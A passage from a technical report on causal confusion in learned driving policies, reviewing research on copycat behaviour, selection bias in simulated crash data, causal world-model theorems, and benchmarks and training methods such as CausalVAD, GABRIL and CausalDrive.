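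Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They argue that it arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy's inputs reveal the previous action. Two successive camera frames are enough, since they show whether the car is moving. This explains why, in several earlier projects, policies given only the current frame did better than policies also given past frames, even though a single frame can't show how fast another car is going.

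Wen and colleagues looked for policies that copied their own past actions in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from only its last nine actions. In all six tasks, the predictions were more accurate for the imitator than for the expert it had learned from. The squared error was about 38 times smaller for a simulated humanoid and three times smaller for a running robot called Half-Cheetah. Some Half-Cheetah policies never started moving. Policies with a stronger tendency to repeat their actions got lower rewards.

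They reduced the problem by training the network to discard information in its inputs about the previous action, except what also helps predict the next one. The method needs only recordings, which is an advantage for driving, but it requires knowing beforehand that the previous action is the spurious cue.

### A van that always blocks the view

Generated crashes can create the same ambiguity. Suppose every crash in a training set involves a parked van that hides a pedestrian. One policy learns to slow down for vans, and another learns to slow down when something hides part of the pavement. Both act identically in every training scene and receive the same rewards, so no training method that compares rewards can distinguish them. More scenes of the same kind would not help. The network will learn whichever rule is easier, and a van may well be easier to recognise than a hidden stretch of pavement.

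A van placed where it blocks nothing would separate the two rules. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, who were still working on causal confusion in simulated driving last year, give the general condition. Let s stand for the features that should determine the action and t for all the others. A policy π that receives the observation o is robust if

$$P\big(\pi(o) \mid \text{do}(s, t)\big) = P\big(\pi(o) \mid \text{do}(s, t')\big)$$

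for every s, t and t′. In other words, changing the irrelevant features must never change the action. (As they point out, a policy that always does the same thing also passes, so the condition is not enough for good driving.) Checking it for the van requires scenes with the same view and no van, or the same van and a clear view, and the training set has neither.

A search for collisions tends to remove such scenes even when the generator starts with them. In the invented example from the start of this report, a car hits an emerging pedestrian 20% of the time if its view is blocked and 2% of the time if its view is clear. If half the vans block the view and pedestrians step out equally often in both cases, 91% of the crashes near vans will involve a blocked view. A generator that searches for the most dangerous positions will push that share towards 100%.

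If a few contrasting scenes remain in the data, showing them to the policy more often may help, though this cannot supply scenes that the data don't contain. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) investigates this approach for policies trained on fixed recordings. It notes that earlier methods for rebalancing data worked only when a person already knew the source of the confusion.

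### What a file of crashes leaves out

Selecting crashes can also create a correlation between causes that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a hidden pedestrian steps out in 10% of simulated scenes and the car skids in 20%. The two are independent, and either is enough to cause a crash. In 1,000 scenes the expected numbers are:

| | Scenes | Crashes | Crashes with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
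| Skid | 200 | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| No skid | 800 | 80 | 80 (100%) |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 100 (36%) |

Skids and pedestrians are unrelated across all scenes, but among the crashes, a car that did not skid must have encountered a pedestrian, because one of the two must have caused the crash. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists this selection by a common effect, along with confounding, as a source of spurious correlation.

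The distortion matters because the pedestrian is hidden, so the policy has to estimate the risk from what it can sense, such as tyre grip. If it were trained only on the 280 crashes, it would learn that a pedestrian is ten times as likely when the tyres grip as when they don't. Training on the 720 safe scenes as well removes this distortion.

Few training methods use only crashes. CAT, for example, simulates its chosen attack whether or not the driving policy avoids a collision. But it selects the attack by its predicted chance of a collision, so it still filters scenes by that outcome, though less strictly than a method that uses only crashes.

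In the position paper *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that crash prediction must learn from crashes that did not happen. Part of their argument is statistical. Using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, they conclude that learning from crashes alone is inefficient, as Liu and Feng's work on rarity would also suggest. They propose adding near misses, which they define as scenes in which a model's estimated probability of a crash exceeds some threshold. Near misses are far more common than crashes. A large American study of ordinary people's driving recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes.

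Near misses are hard to identify, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The usual measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Very low values clearly signal danger, but there is no agreement on what a value between 1 and 2.5 seconds means, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Using a threshold also selects scenes by their danger, so a dataset of only near misses would still show the false link between skids and pedestrians, though more weakly. Near misses are useful examples, but the data must still include safe scenes.

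Li and colleagues also want researchers to study causes by asking what would have happened in an ordinary scene if a driver had reacted later or the road had been wetter. This would compare a crash with its closest safe alternative, a comparison that crash records alone lack. They propose a research programme and do not report a working system. The programme also depends on simulators to answer these counterfactual questions, although the same paper strongly criticises simulators.

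### Where a simulator gets its causes

Programmers write a simulator's causal rules, or a neural network learns them from recordings, and in either case the rules can differ from how real traffic behaves.

A simulator will understate the danger of a parked van if its pedestrian follows a script that ignores what the pedestrian can see. In the simulation, the van raises the crash rate by hiding the pedestrian from the car. A real van also hides the car from the pedestrian, who might otherwise have waited. The simulator leaves out this second effect, the causal arrow from the van to the pedestrian, and running it more times will not correct the error.

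Li and colleagues describe a similar omission. Simulators usually vary physical conditions such as tyre grip and visibility independently, which leaves out any common cause. If grip and visibility are each bad 1% of the time, both are bad together in one scene out of 10,000. On a real road, heavy rain causes both, so the combination could be close to a hundred times as common, even if each condition alone is no more common than in the simulator.

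Learned traffic models inherit the confounders in their recordings. Suppose half of all drivers brake to let another car in, and people who want to change lanes can usually tell which drivers will, from a wave or a glance. Suppose that, as a result, 90% of recorded cut-ins happen in front of a driver who brakes. A model trained on positions and speeds will then predict braking after 90% of cut-ins. If a generator makes an adversary cut in at random, real drivers would brake only half the time, so the model understates failures to yield by a factor of five. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) states that most learned simulators treat interactions as correlations of this kind.

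More recordings would not correct the 90%. Shao explains that identifying a true effect when a confounder is hidden requires further assumptions about how the data arose. A common one is that the data contain an instrumental variable, something that shifts the action but affects the outcome only through that action. In Shao's airline example, the price of fuel changes ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly. A lane that ends might be an instrument for cut-ins, since drivers have to merge in front of whoever is there. But the drivers behind would also expect a merge, so the lane ending would affect the outcome in another way and would not be a valid instrument.

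### Why simulation might still teach causes

A simulator does, however, allow controlled experiments. When a generator makes a car cut in, it intervenes in the traffic, and logs of real traffic contain nothing comparable. The simulator can also record every variable it uses, so none needs to remain hidden. This matters because *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, without unobserved confounders, the data an agent gathers by acting are enough to identify which variables directly influence which.

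An engineer can also choose how each run begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use that freedom to find and mask spurious cues. Their method doesn't require an expert to question, a reward or a causal graph. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never masks a feature that influenced the expert, and they demonstrate it on two small control problems.

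A policy that learns by driving makes its own interventions, so each time it brakes, it observes the effect. A policy that waits for the dashboard brake light before braking would hit the first pedestrian it met, receive the penalty and have to change. Closed-loop crash training should therefore correct both this error and the copycat error, which is a real advantage over imitation. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes that one might go further and assume that such a learner is immune to spurious correlations, because it directly observes the effects of its actions.

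A video game experiment shows why that would be going too far. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned in closed loop, from millions of their own actions, in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right. Their actions had tested the effect of running and jumping, but the coin never moved during training, so reaching the coin and going right always earned the same reward. The van and the blocked view pose the same problem.

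*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find it wherever it was placed. A modest amount of variation in training can therefore greatly improve generalization, provided it is in the right variable.

An adversary's interventions also differ from those in a controlled experiment because they aren't chosen at random. Parking vans at random makes their positions unrelated to everything else on the street, but an adversary attacks where the attack will succeed. If cutting in works best on wet roads, cut-ins and wet roads will be correlated in the training data, although neither causes the other. Generators such as STRIVE and CAT start from a recorded scene that ended safely, and comparing that scene with the altered one shows that the adversary's new path caused the crash,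 but not which feature of the path mattered or whether the same path would have been harmless on a dry road.

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) tested whether the purpose of an agent's interventions affects what can be learned from them. In a small grid world, they rewarded an agent for actions that exposed errors in a causal model of that world. Its data led to better causal models than data from an agent acting randomly or one pursuing the ordinary task, although all three intervened constantly. Driving is far more complex than a grid world, but no other comparison bears as closely on what a search for collisions fails to reveal about their causes.

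### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) supports a more ambitious version of the reply. It proves that an agent able to cope with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure, no matter how its designers trained it.

A causal graph represents the environment and ends in a utility, the number the agent tries to maximise. A change is an intervention that resets a variable or shifts its values, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred and chooses a policy in response. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the expected utility it achieves. If the regret is at most δ under every such change, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility.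 The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The model may omit weak causal links.

An invented case shows how choices can reveal probabilities. A car must either slow down, at a cost of 1, or keep going, which costs nothing unless a pedestrian steps out, in which case it costs 2,000. The car can't see the street. An experimenter announces that with probability q the street is busy, and that otherwise nobody will step out. If p is the chance of a pedestrian on a busy street, slowing down is better when 2,000qp is more than 1. The experimenter raises q gradually and sees the car switch from going to slowing at q = 0.05, so

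$$p = \frac{1}{2{,}000 \times 0.05} = 1\%.$$

With a quiet street, the switch comes at q = 0.5, and p is 0.1%. Because the experimenter set the kind of street, the difference between the two results shows that the street causally influences how often pedestrians step out. If the car is allowed a regret of 0.1, it may switch a little early or late, and the first estimate becomes a range from 0.9% to 1.1%. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this kind of measurement for each variable, working backwards from the utility.

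The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must have low regret under interventions on every variable, singly and in mixtures. Some changes in the environment must alter the best policy. The agent's decision must not affect the utility by changing the environment. This excludes driving, because braking changes what the car behind does. Even when the assumptions hold, there can be exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments.

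A policy that confuses vans with blocked views can't meet the regret condition, because one of the changes is to park vans where they hide nothing. The theorem therefore implies that if crash training made a policy robust to every such change, the policy would have had to learn the causes. It doesn't show that crash training does this. CAT, for instance, varied only the path of one vehicle. Richens and Everitt caution that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, however strong the incentive. They expect that robustness to fewer changes still requires some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

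### Replies and extensions

Later work has removed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment. A shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car, which occupies a lane and affects the traffic around it. That version assumes perfectly optimal policies, and its algorithm doesn't recover the probabilities of variables that the decision directly influences. In driving, those variables would include how the driver behind reacts when the car brakes.

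Another result starts from goals instead of changes in the environment. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, an agent that can reliably achieve goals made up of n successive steps must encode the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where δ is now its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The bound is weak for rare events. If P is one in a million and δ is close to zero, the permitted error falls to the size of P itself only when n is about two million. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn transitions of low probability, which in driving include most of those that lead to a crash. They also show that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

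Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes low regret on average rather than in every case, which is a much more realistic condition for a neural network. The agent's choices still reveal the effects of interventions, but in general they do not reveal counterfactuals. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must make a distinction its tasks never test, such as the one between vans and blocked views in the van example.

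In all these results, the agent knows what has changed or which goal it has. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that this is unnatural, because real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt had already argued that an agent that copes with unannounced changes needs at least as much knowledge as one that is told about them, because it could also cope with announced changes by ignoring the announcement.

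In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) analyze cases where the same view calls for different actions. For example, drivers might let others merge in one town but not in another. The view at the end of the lane is the same in both towns, but the right action differs, so a policy that does well in both must hold something in memory that tells them apart. If the wrong action lowers the return by 100, the car always reaches the merge, discounting is negligible and the policy's regret is 5, then the contents of its memory in the two towns must differ by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the same action is right in both towns, the policy doesn't need to distinguish them.

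The Alignment Forum post also raises an objection that these extensions do not answer. The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal graph by querying the agent in the right way, but not that the agent contains such a graph or uses one to decide. Similarly, economists can derive a utility function from a person's bets without assuming that the person calculates with it. This may not matter much for road safety, since engineers want a policy that responds correctly to every change, but it matters to anyone who hopes to find the causes of crashes by inspecting the network.

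### The scenes a collision search passes over

The claim that simulated crashes cannot teach causes is therefore too strong. A simulator can place a van anywhere, and a policy that learned from enough well-chosen scenes would have to respond to the right feature. The fault lies in the objective that chooses the scenes. Here is how the two rules for slowing down fare in four kinds of scene:

| Scene | Slows for vans | Slows for blocked views |
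|---|---|---|
| Van, view blocked | Slows | Slows |
| Van, view clear | Slows needlessly | Keeps going |
| Hedge, view blocked | Keeps going, may hit a pedestrian | Slows |
| No van, view clear | Keeps going | Keeps going |

Only the middle two rows distinguish between the rules. A collision search can find the hedge if the generator is able to place hedges, because a policy that slows only for vans will crash there. This favours adversaries that keep adapting to the policy, since each new attack can expose a rule that was too narrow. But the search is not rewarded for producing a van with a clear view, because nobody crashes in that scene and its score is zero. A policy can therefore go on braking for harmless vans indefinitely. Collision objectives seldom reveal such false alarms, which may be partly why adversarial training tends to make policies too cautious.

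Other objectives, such as regret, would call for both scenes. Needless braking has a small regret, an avoidable crash has a large one, and a crash that no driver could have avoided has none. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this idea to simple games like CoinRun. It trains agents to reduce their worst-case regret and tests them on "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and a plausible substitute lead to different behaviour.

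Another way to choose scenarios is to look for disagreement between policies. When de Haan and colleagues could question the expert only a limited number of times, they chose the situations where policies that ignored different inputs disagreed most. A scenario generator could do the same with one policy that ignores vans and another that ignores blocked views, which would lead it directly to the scenarios in the middle rows of the table. Someone would still have to include hedges in the simulator and think of separating the van from the view it blocks.

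## Tests of whether driving models respond to causes, and training meant to make them

Testers can check whether a driving model responds to causes by editing existing scenes, which requires no new objects in the simulator. The model first plans a path through the original scene. The tester then removes something that should not matter, such as a car parked on the far side of the road, and runs the model again. Finally, the tester restores the car, removes something that should matter, such as a pedestrian in the lane, and runs the model a third time. A model that responds to causes should plan almost the same path without the parked car and a different one without the pedestrian.

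### Removing one thing at a time

Both comparisons are needed, because a policy that never reacts to anything passes the first, and one that reacts to any change in the picture passes the second. The useful measure is the difference between the two reactions. Erasing an object leaves a patch unlike anything in the training data, so a careful tester also erases some empty background to see how much the patch alone affects the model.

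In recorded scenes, removing a parked car that didn't influence the human driver is easier to score than removing a pedestrian who did. The recorded path is still the right answer after the parked car is removed, so the tester can measure how much the model's error grows. But nobody knows what the driver would have done without the pedestrian, so the tester can only check whether the model's output changed. An unchanged output isn't always a mistake, because a car facing both a pedestrian and a red light should brake even if the pedestrian is removed.

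Researchers at Waymo applied this design in 2022 in CausalAgents, a benchmark made from the company's recordings of real traffic. It tests forecasting models, which predict where road users will go next. People labelled the road users that mattered in each scene, and the benchmark deletes others to see whether a model's predictions shift. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025), which built on these labels, defines a causal road user as one whose presence directly affects what the ego vehicle does. According to that paper, CausalAgents showed that many forecasting models are overly sensitive to road users that are not causal.

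This matters for adversarial training because CAT uses a forecasting model to propose its attacks. If an irrelevant car can change the forecast, it can also change which attack looks plausible. The causal labels also have a weakness, because the person labeling a car has to judge how the driver would have behaved without it, and the recording shows only the drive with it.

### World models that expect to control every car

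Schofield and colleagues tested simulators instead of driving policies. A world model used for traffic simulation normally moves every vehicle, including the ego vehicle. When a developer trains a driving policy inside it, the policy takes over the ego vehicle, and the world model has to respond to a car it doesn't control.

In one of their examples, the ego vehicle approaches a junction. When the world model controls everything, the ego vehicle drives through without slowing down. When the researchers make it follow its recorded path instead, it stops as the light turns yellow, and the simulated car behind runs into it. A policy trained in this simulator would be penalized for stopping, so it might learn not to stop.

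The researchers repeated this comparison in 4,393 scenes from Waymo's recordings, simulating 32 futures for each. They used a standard realism score, which measures how probable the recorded speeds, distances, collisions and similar quantities are under the simulated futures. They counted a simulation as confused if replaying the ego vehicle's path lowered this score by more than 0.05, either for all scored vehicles or for those other than the ego vehicle.

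| World model | Realism score | Scenes with confused traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

The realism score alone is a poor guide to choosing a simulator for training. GUMP produced more realistic traffic than TrafficBots, but the replayed car confused it more than twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's low rate of confusion to its open-loop training, in which the model predicts from recorded traffic and never learns to rely on controlling all the traffic. Their remedy, control dropout, gives TrafficBots some of the same experience. During training, each vehicle has a 10% chance of following its recording instead of the model's prediction. This more than halved the confusion and slightly reduced realism.

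Replaying the ego vehicle hurt realism most for the vehicles that CausalAgents labels as causal. Their realism shifted by 0.042 on average, compared with 0.025 for the vehicles that the standard score covers. A policy in training has to deal with these causal vehicles, but the standard score can leave them out. Schofield and colleagues expect that a policy penalised for the simulator's mistakes may avoid interaction or become too cautious, which is also a known side effect of adversarial training.

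However, this test is easier than it looks, because the surrounding drivers actually reacted to the replayed path. A world model can therefore do well by predicting the recorded future, even if its predictions depend little on the ego vehicle. But a policy in training does things that nobody recorded. SMART's 0.6% shows that an outside car doesn't disrupt its traffic, but not that a simulated driver would brake if that car swerved in front.

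### Reasons given in words

Some developers build driving software on vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Such a model can write out its reasons before it decides what to do, and these may include a counterfactual, such as "there would have been no collision if the pedestrian had waited." Developers hope that training on such sentences will make the decisions themselves depend on causes.

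Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this with five small open models. They trained two versions of each on 6,661 dashcam videos, some of which showed an accident or the moments before one. Both versions described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going. One version also wrote a counterfactual question and answer before choosing. A larger model wrote the training answers, and people who checked 100 of them judged 86 usable.

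The counterfactuals made the models more cautious. With them, one of the five, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rose from 21.7% to 45.7% correct in scenes where it should have stopped, and fell from 59.3% to 45.1% where it should have kept going. Keeping going was correct in half of the 1,344 test videos, so the model's overall accuracy works out slightly lower with counterfactuals (43%) than without (45%). Always answering "keep going" would have scored 50%. In a separate test on accident-free videos, the model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with counterfactuals and 25% without.

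Greater caution could still reflect a better grasp of causes, so Oh and Lee also ran an erasure test. In frames from just before a collision, they masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a piece of background, and counted how often the decision changed.

| Model | Trained with counterfactuals | Cause masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
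| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| InternVL2-2B | No | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| InternVL2-2B | Yes | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | No | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | Yes | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mostly when the cause disappeared. The models hardly distinguished between the three cases. Across the 16 versions Oh and Lee tested, including some trained further with reinforcement learning, masking the cause changed decisions at most 4.7 percentage points more often than masking an irrelevant object. Counterfactual training didn't reliably widen this gap, and in VideoLLaMA2-7B it removed the small gap there was.

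The models' decisions changed 46% of the time when a piece of background disappeared, so they are unstable whatever the cause. Running the unaltered video twice would show how much of that change is chance. These models are also far weaker than the best available now, and Oh and Lee say their conclusions may not carry over to closed models or to models specialised for driving. The experiment still refutes the assumption that a model that writes causal sentences must be using causes.

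Oh and Lee found the same caution in ordinary driving. They trained a model on an existing counterfactual driving dataset. In scenes where the human driver had moved at least 30 centimetres sideways, the model planned such a move 6% of the time, compared with 18% for a model trained without counterfactuals. Most driving in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, is straight ahead, so plans with fewer sideways moves can lower the average error there. A better score on nuScenes may therefore not reflect better reasoning.

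CausalDriveBench, another 2026 benchmark, tested models that both answer questions and plan paths. Oh and Lee report no correlation between the accuracy of a model's answers to causal questions and the accuracy of its predicted trajectories. A model may identify the right cause without using it to plan, or plan well but explain its choices badly. Part of the mismatch may also come from the measure, since closeness to a recorded path is a poor guide to how a model drives in closed loop. Either way, a developer can't use good answers as evidence of good driving, or the reverse.

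### Subtracting the context

Changing the network or its training might make a model respond to causes if words don't. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) is the most explicit attempt. It modifies VAD, an end-to-end driving network that summarises a scene as a set of vectors (lists of numbers) for objects, map elements, the predicted motion of other road users and the ego vehicle.

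Tang and colleagues draw a causal graph of the network itself. The camera images feed a bird's-eye view of the scene, which feeds the object and map vectors. These feed the motion vectors, and the motion and map vectors feed the plan. The designers know these arrows because they built the network. They have to assume where the confounders are, and they name three sources of confounding:

- Some things usually appear together. If most pedestrians in the recordings are near a pushchair, the network may use the pushchair to recognise the pedestrian.
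- The object and map vectors come from the same bird's-eye view, so they vary together. The network then can't easily tell whether another car is responding to the traffic or to the shape of the lane.
- The planner's inputs are correlated. If other cars brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down at junctions, including empty ones, and to react late when a car brakes elsewhere.

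In each case a context z influences both an internal vector S and the output Y. The standard remedy is the adjustment that gave the van's real effect in the parked-van example:

$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(S)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S, z)\, P(z).$$

In the van example, z was the type of street, which an operator could look up. Nobody has recorded or even defined z here, so Tang and colleagues approximate the adjustment in three steps.

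1. They run an already trained VAD over all the training data, collect its vectors and sort them into clusters. The centres of the clusters, 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for motion, form a "confounder dictionary" of typical contexts, which then stays fixed.
2. They add modules to a new copy of VAD. For a vector S, a module compares S with the dictionary entries of another type and mixes the most similar ones into an estimate C of what the context has contributed. It then computes

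$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - G \otimes C,$$

where G is a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each component to remove. A similar subtraction corrects the scores with which the network classifies objects and map elements.

3. They train the whole network from scratch, with the same loss as the original VAD.

Tang and colleagues describe a bus that cuts in from the next lane. Vehicles on straight lanes nearly always go straight, so VAD overlooks the bus's sideways movement. In an invented version with two numbers, the motion vector might be 0.9 for "following a straight lane" and 0.3 for "moving sideways". If C is 0.8 and 0, and G is 0.9 for the first number, the cleaned vector is 0.18 and 0.3. The sideways movement now stands out. (Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers have no such clear meanings.)

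The link between this subtraction and an intervention is loose. To derive it, Tang and colleagues assume that the network's internal scores are the sum of a causal part and a context part:

$$\phi(S,z) \approx \phi_{\text{causal}}(S) + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{spur}}(z).$$

The adjustment averages over contexts, which leaves the causal part plus the average context part. But in Tang and colleagues' derivation, the output of an ordinary network equals the same sum, and they then subtract the average context part from it. By these equations, the ordinary network would already give the adjusted answer. The method makes more sense as a way to remove whatever is typical of a context, and they call it an approximation, not a proof that the true effect can be identified.

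A context can also be typical without being spurious. A cluster of vectors from school streets would count as a context, although a school is a good reason to slow down. The network uses the same recordings and loss that produced the original shortcuts to learn how much to subtract. If a spurious cue helps predict what the human driver does, keeping it helps lower the loss. Tang and colleagues argue that freezing the dictionary prevents the network from making the subtraction trivial, but freezing it doesn't identify which parts are spurious.

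### What CausalVAD's results show

On nuScenes, the average distance between planned and human paths fell from 0.74 metres with the small version of VAD to 0.54 metres, and the share of plans that would have hit something fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. In turns, which are rare in the data, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. These are open-loop results, though, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the relatively simple scenes in nuScenes lead end-to-end models to make too little use of what they perceive.

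Tang and colleagues also ran the network, without further training, in the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. It completed 19.4% of routes, compared with 14.2% for the small VAD and 48.6% for DriveMoE, a model optimised for closed-loop driving. The gain over VAD is better evidence than the nuScenes figures because the new environment looks different and the car's mistakes affect what happens next. But the network still failed about four routes in five, so it has not learned what Tang and colleagues call the universal causal laws of driving.

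Unlike most work on such methods, the CausalVAD paper also tests the effect of changing the network's inputs. When the ego vehicle's reported speed was set to zero, the error of the small VAD rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres and that of CausalVAD from 0.54 to 4.80. The paper interprets this as weaker dependence on the speed shortcut, but the errors grew by similar factors, 9.4 for the small VAD and 8.9 for CausalVAD. The factors differed widely only at an unrealistic reported speed of 100 metres per second, where they were 25 for the small VAD and 11 for CausalVAD.

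Speed is also a poor choice of irrelevant input. A moving car can't be stationary a moment later, so a good planner has to use the car's speed, and a false reading should disturb its plan. Another test added noise to the internal map or motion vectors. At the highest noise level, the small VAD's collision rate rose from 0.44% to about 2%, and CausalVAD's rose from 0.11% to less than 0.5%. Other vehicles and the road layout also matter to planning, so this test measures resistance to noise rather than the ability to tell relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Deleting a pushchair and then the pedestrian beside it would test the claim more directly.

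### Changing what the network copies

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute the problem to the human path that the network learns to copy. Drivers drift slightly to one side because of habit, weather or brief inattention. Nothing in the scene explains the drift, so a network trained to reproduce it may associate it with something irrelevant.

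The designers therefore take most of the training signal from the road and the traffic. If a point on the human's path is close enough to the centre line of the target lane, training replaces it with the nearest point on that line. A second loss teaches the network to choose the right lane, and a third penalises plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other vehicles, much like the collision penalty in ChauffeurNet. "Causal" here means that the plan responds to lanes and moving vehicles, which the designers assume are the proper causes of driving decisions.

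The resulting policy succeeded on 48.6% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 15.0% for VAD. In merging and overtaking, the researchers' own network succeeded 14.9% of the time with imitation alone and 54.2% with all three new losses. Without the imitation loss, it still succeeded 33.4% of the time, even though the average distance between its plans and the human's rose from 0.77 to 2.89 metres, so the policy's success evidently did not come from copying the driver closely.

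Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger causal reasoning. But clearer instructions can also improve driving, even if the driver doesn't understand the reasons for them any better. The driving scores and comparisons between versions of the network can't distinguish between these explanations. The policy also scored much worse than VAD for comfort (12.4 against 46.0).

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, published in November, split the human path in two. One part, the nominal intention, is where the car would go if there were no other traffic. The other, the driving style, is how the driver departs from that path to follow, yield or overtake. In their notation the nominal path is

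$$\tau^N \approx \tau \mid \text{do}(\mathcal{A} = \varnothing),$$

where τ is the path driven and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of surrounding road users.

A program builds the nominal path by rule from the map, the navigation command and the car's current position and speed. The path follows the lane centre lines for four seconds at a speed that respects the limits and the curves. This resembles an intervention but is not one, because nobody removes any traffic. One part of the network learns to predict the nominal path, and a diffusion model learns the difference between that path and what the human did. The designers therefore assumed the causal structure, including that other traffic has no direct effect on the intention. Besides reactions to traffic, the difference contains everything else that the rule leaves out, such as personal habits and map errors.

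CausalDrive scored 91.2 on NAVSIM, level with the best earlier method in the comparison, and 89.5 on the benchmark's second version, two points ahead of that method. Its lead grew to 9.9 points in scenes where the human departed furthest from the nominal path. A version that planned only the nominal path scored 78.7 on the first benchmark, mostly because it came too close to other vehicles, which it can't see. Adding the style model raised the score to 89.9.

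These results suggest that the split is a useful way to organise learning, but they don't show whether it is the right one. One could test this by deleting all other vehicles from a scene and checking whether the final path returns to the nominal one. If the policy still slowed down on the empty road, something other than traffic would be causing some of its apparent reactions to traffic.

### Changing what the network relies on

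Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave the human path alone and record where the human looks. GABRIL (short for "gaze-based regularization in imitation learning") assumes that experts look at the things that determine their actions and that irrelevant features don't attract their gaze. An eye tracker followed people during 71 minutes of simulated driving and 1,160 minutes of Atari games. The training loss is

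$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\lVert \phi(\psi(o)) - g \rVert^2,$$

leaving out the averaging over examples. The map g marks where the person looked around that moment, ψ is the part of the network that processes the image o, and φ turns its activity into a map of the same kind. The second term therefore penalises the network for being active where the person wasn't looking. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

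In the driving simulator CARLA, GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting. The 76% in the abstract compares GABRIL's gain with the next best method's, which makes the improvement in driving sound much larger than it was.

The Atari experiments come closer to a causal test. Banayeeanzade and colleagues displayed the player's previous action on the screen, a technique taken from de Haan and colleagues. GABRIL's average gain over plain imitation was 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% in the games with this planted cue. A larger gain when there is a known spurious cue to ignore is what we would expect if the method works for the stated reason. They did not run such a test in the driving simulator.

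Gaze can rule out a cue only if the cue has its own location in the image. A number in the corner of the screen does, but the car's own motion is spread over successive frames, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze couldn't resolve the van example either, because a driver who worries about a hidden pedestrian and a driver who simply distrusts vans both look at the edge of the van.

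KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which shares only its title with the Wayve experiment, addresses the copycat problem. It is an open recipe, released in November, for training a policy that drives from a single front camera. It deals with shortcuts and does not claim to recover a causal graph. Its designers identify two inputs that make shortcuts likely. One is the car's current speed, which predicts its future speed so well that the policy may keep going when the car ahead slows down. The other is a set of target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. The policy may steer towards a target point even when it lies off the road.

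The remedy is to withhold these inputs until the network has learned to do without them. In the first stage, the network learns only to perceive the scene. In the second, it learns to drive with the car's speed as an input but no target points. The third stage adds three target points, each with a 91% chance of being absent. About three-quarters of the training examples (0.91³ ≈ 0.75) contain no target points, so the policy has to keep using the camera.

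The policy also receives an image from one second earlier, so that the planner doesn't have to infer all motion from its own speed. This input carries the risk that Wen and colleagues identified, since a past frame can reveal the car's previous action.

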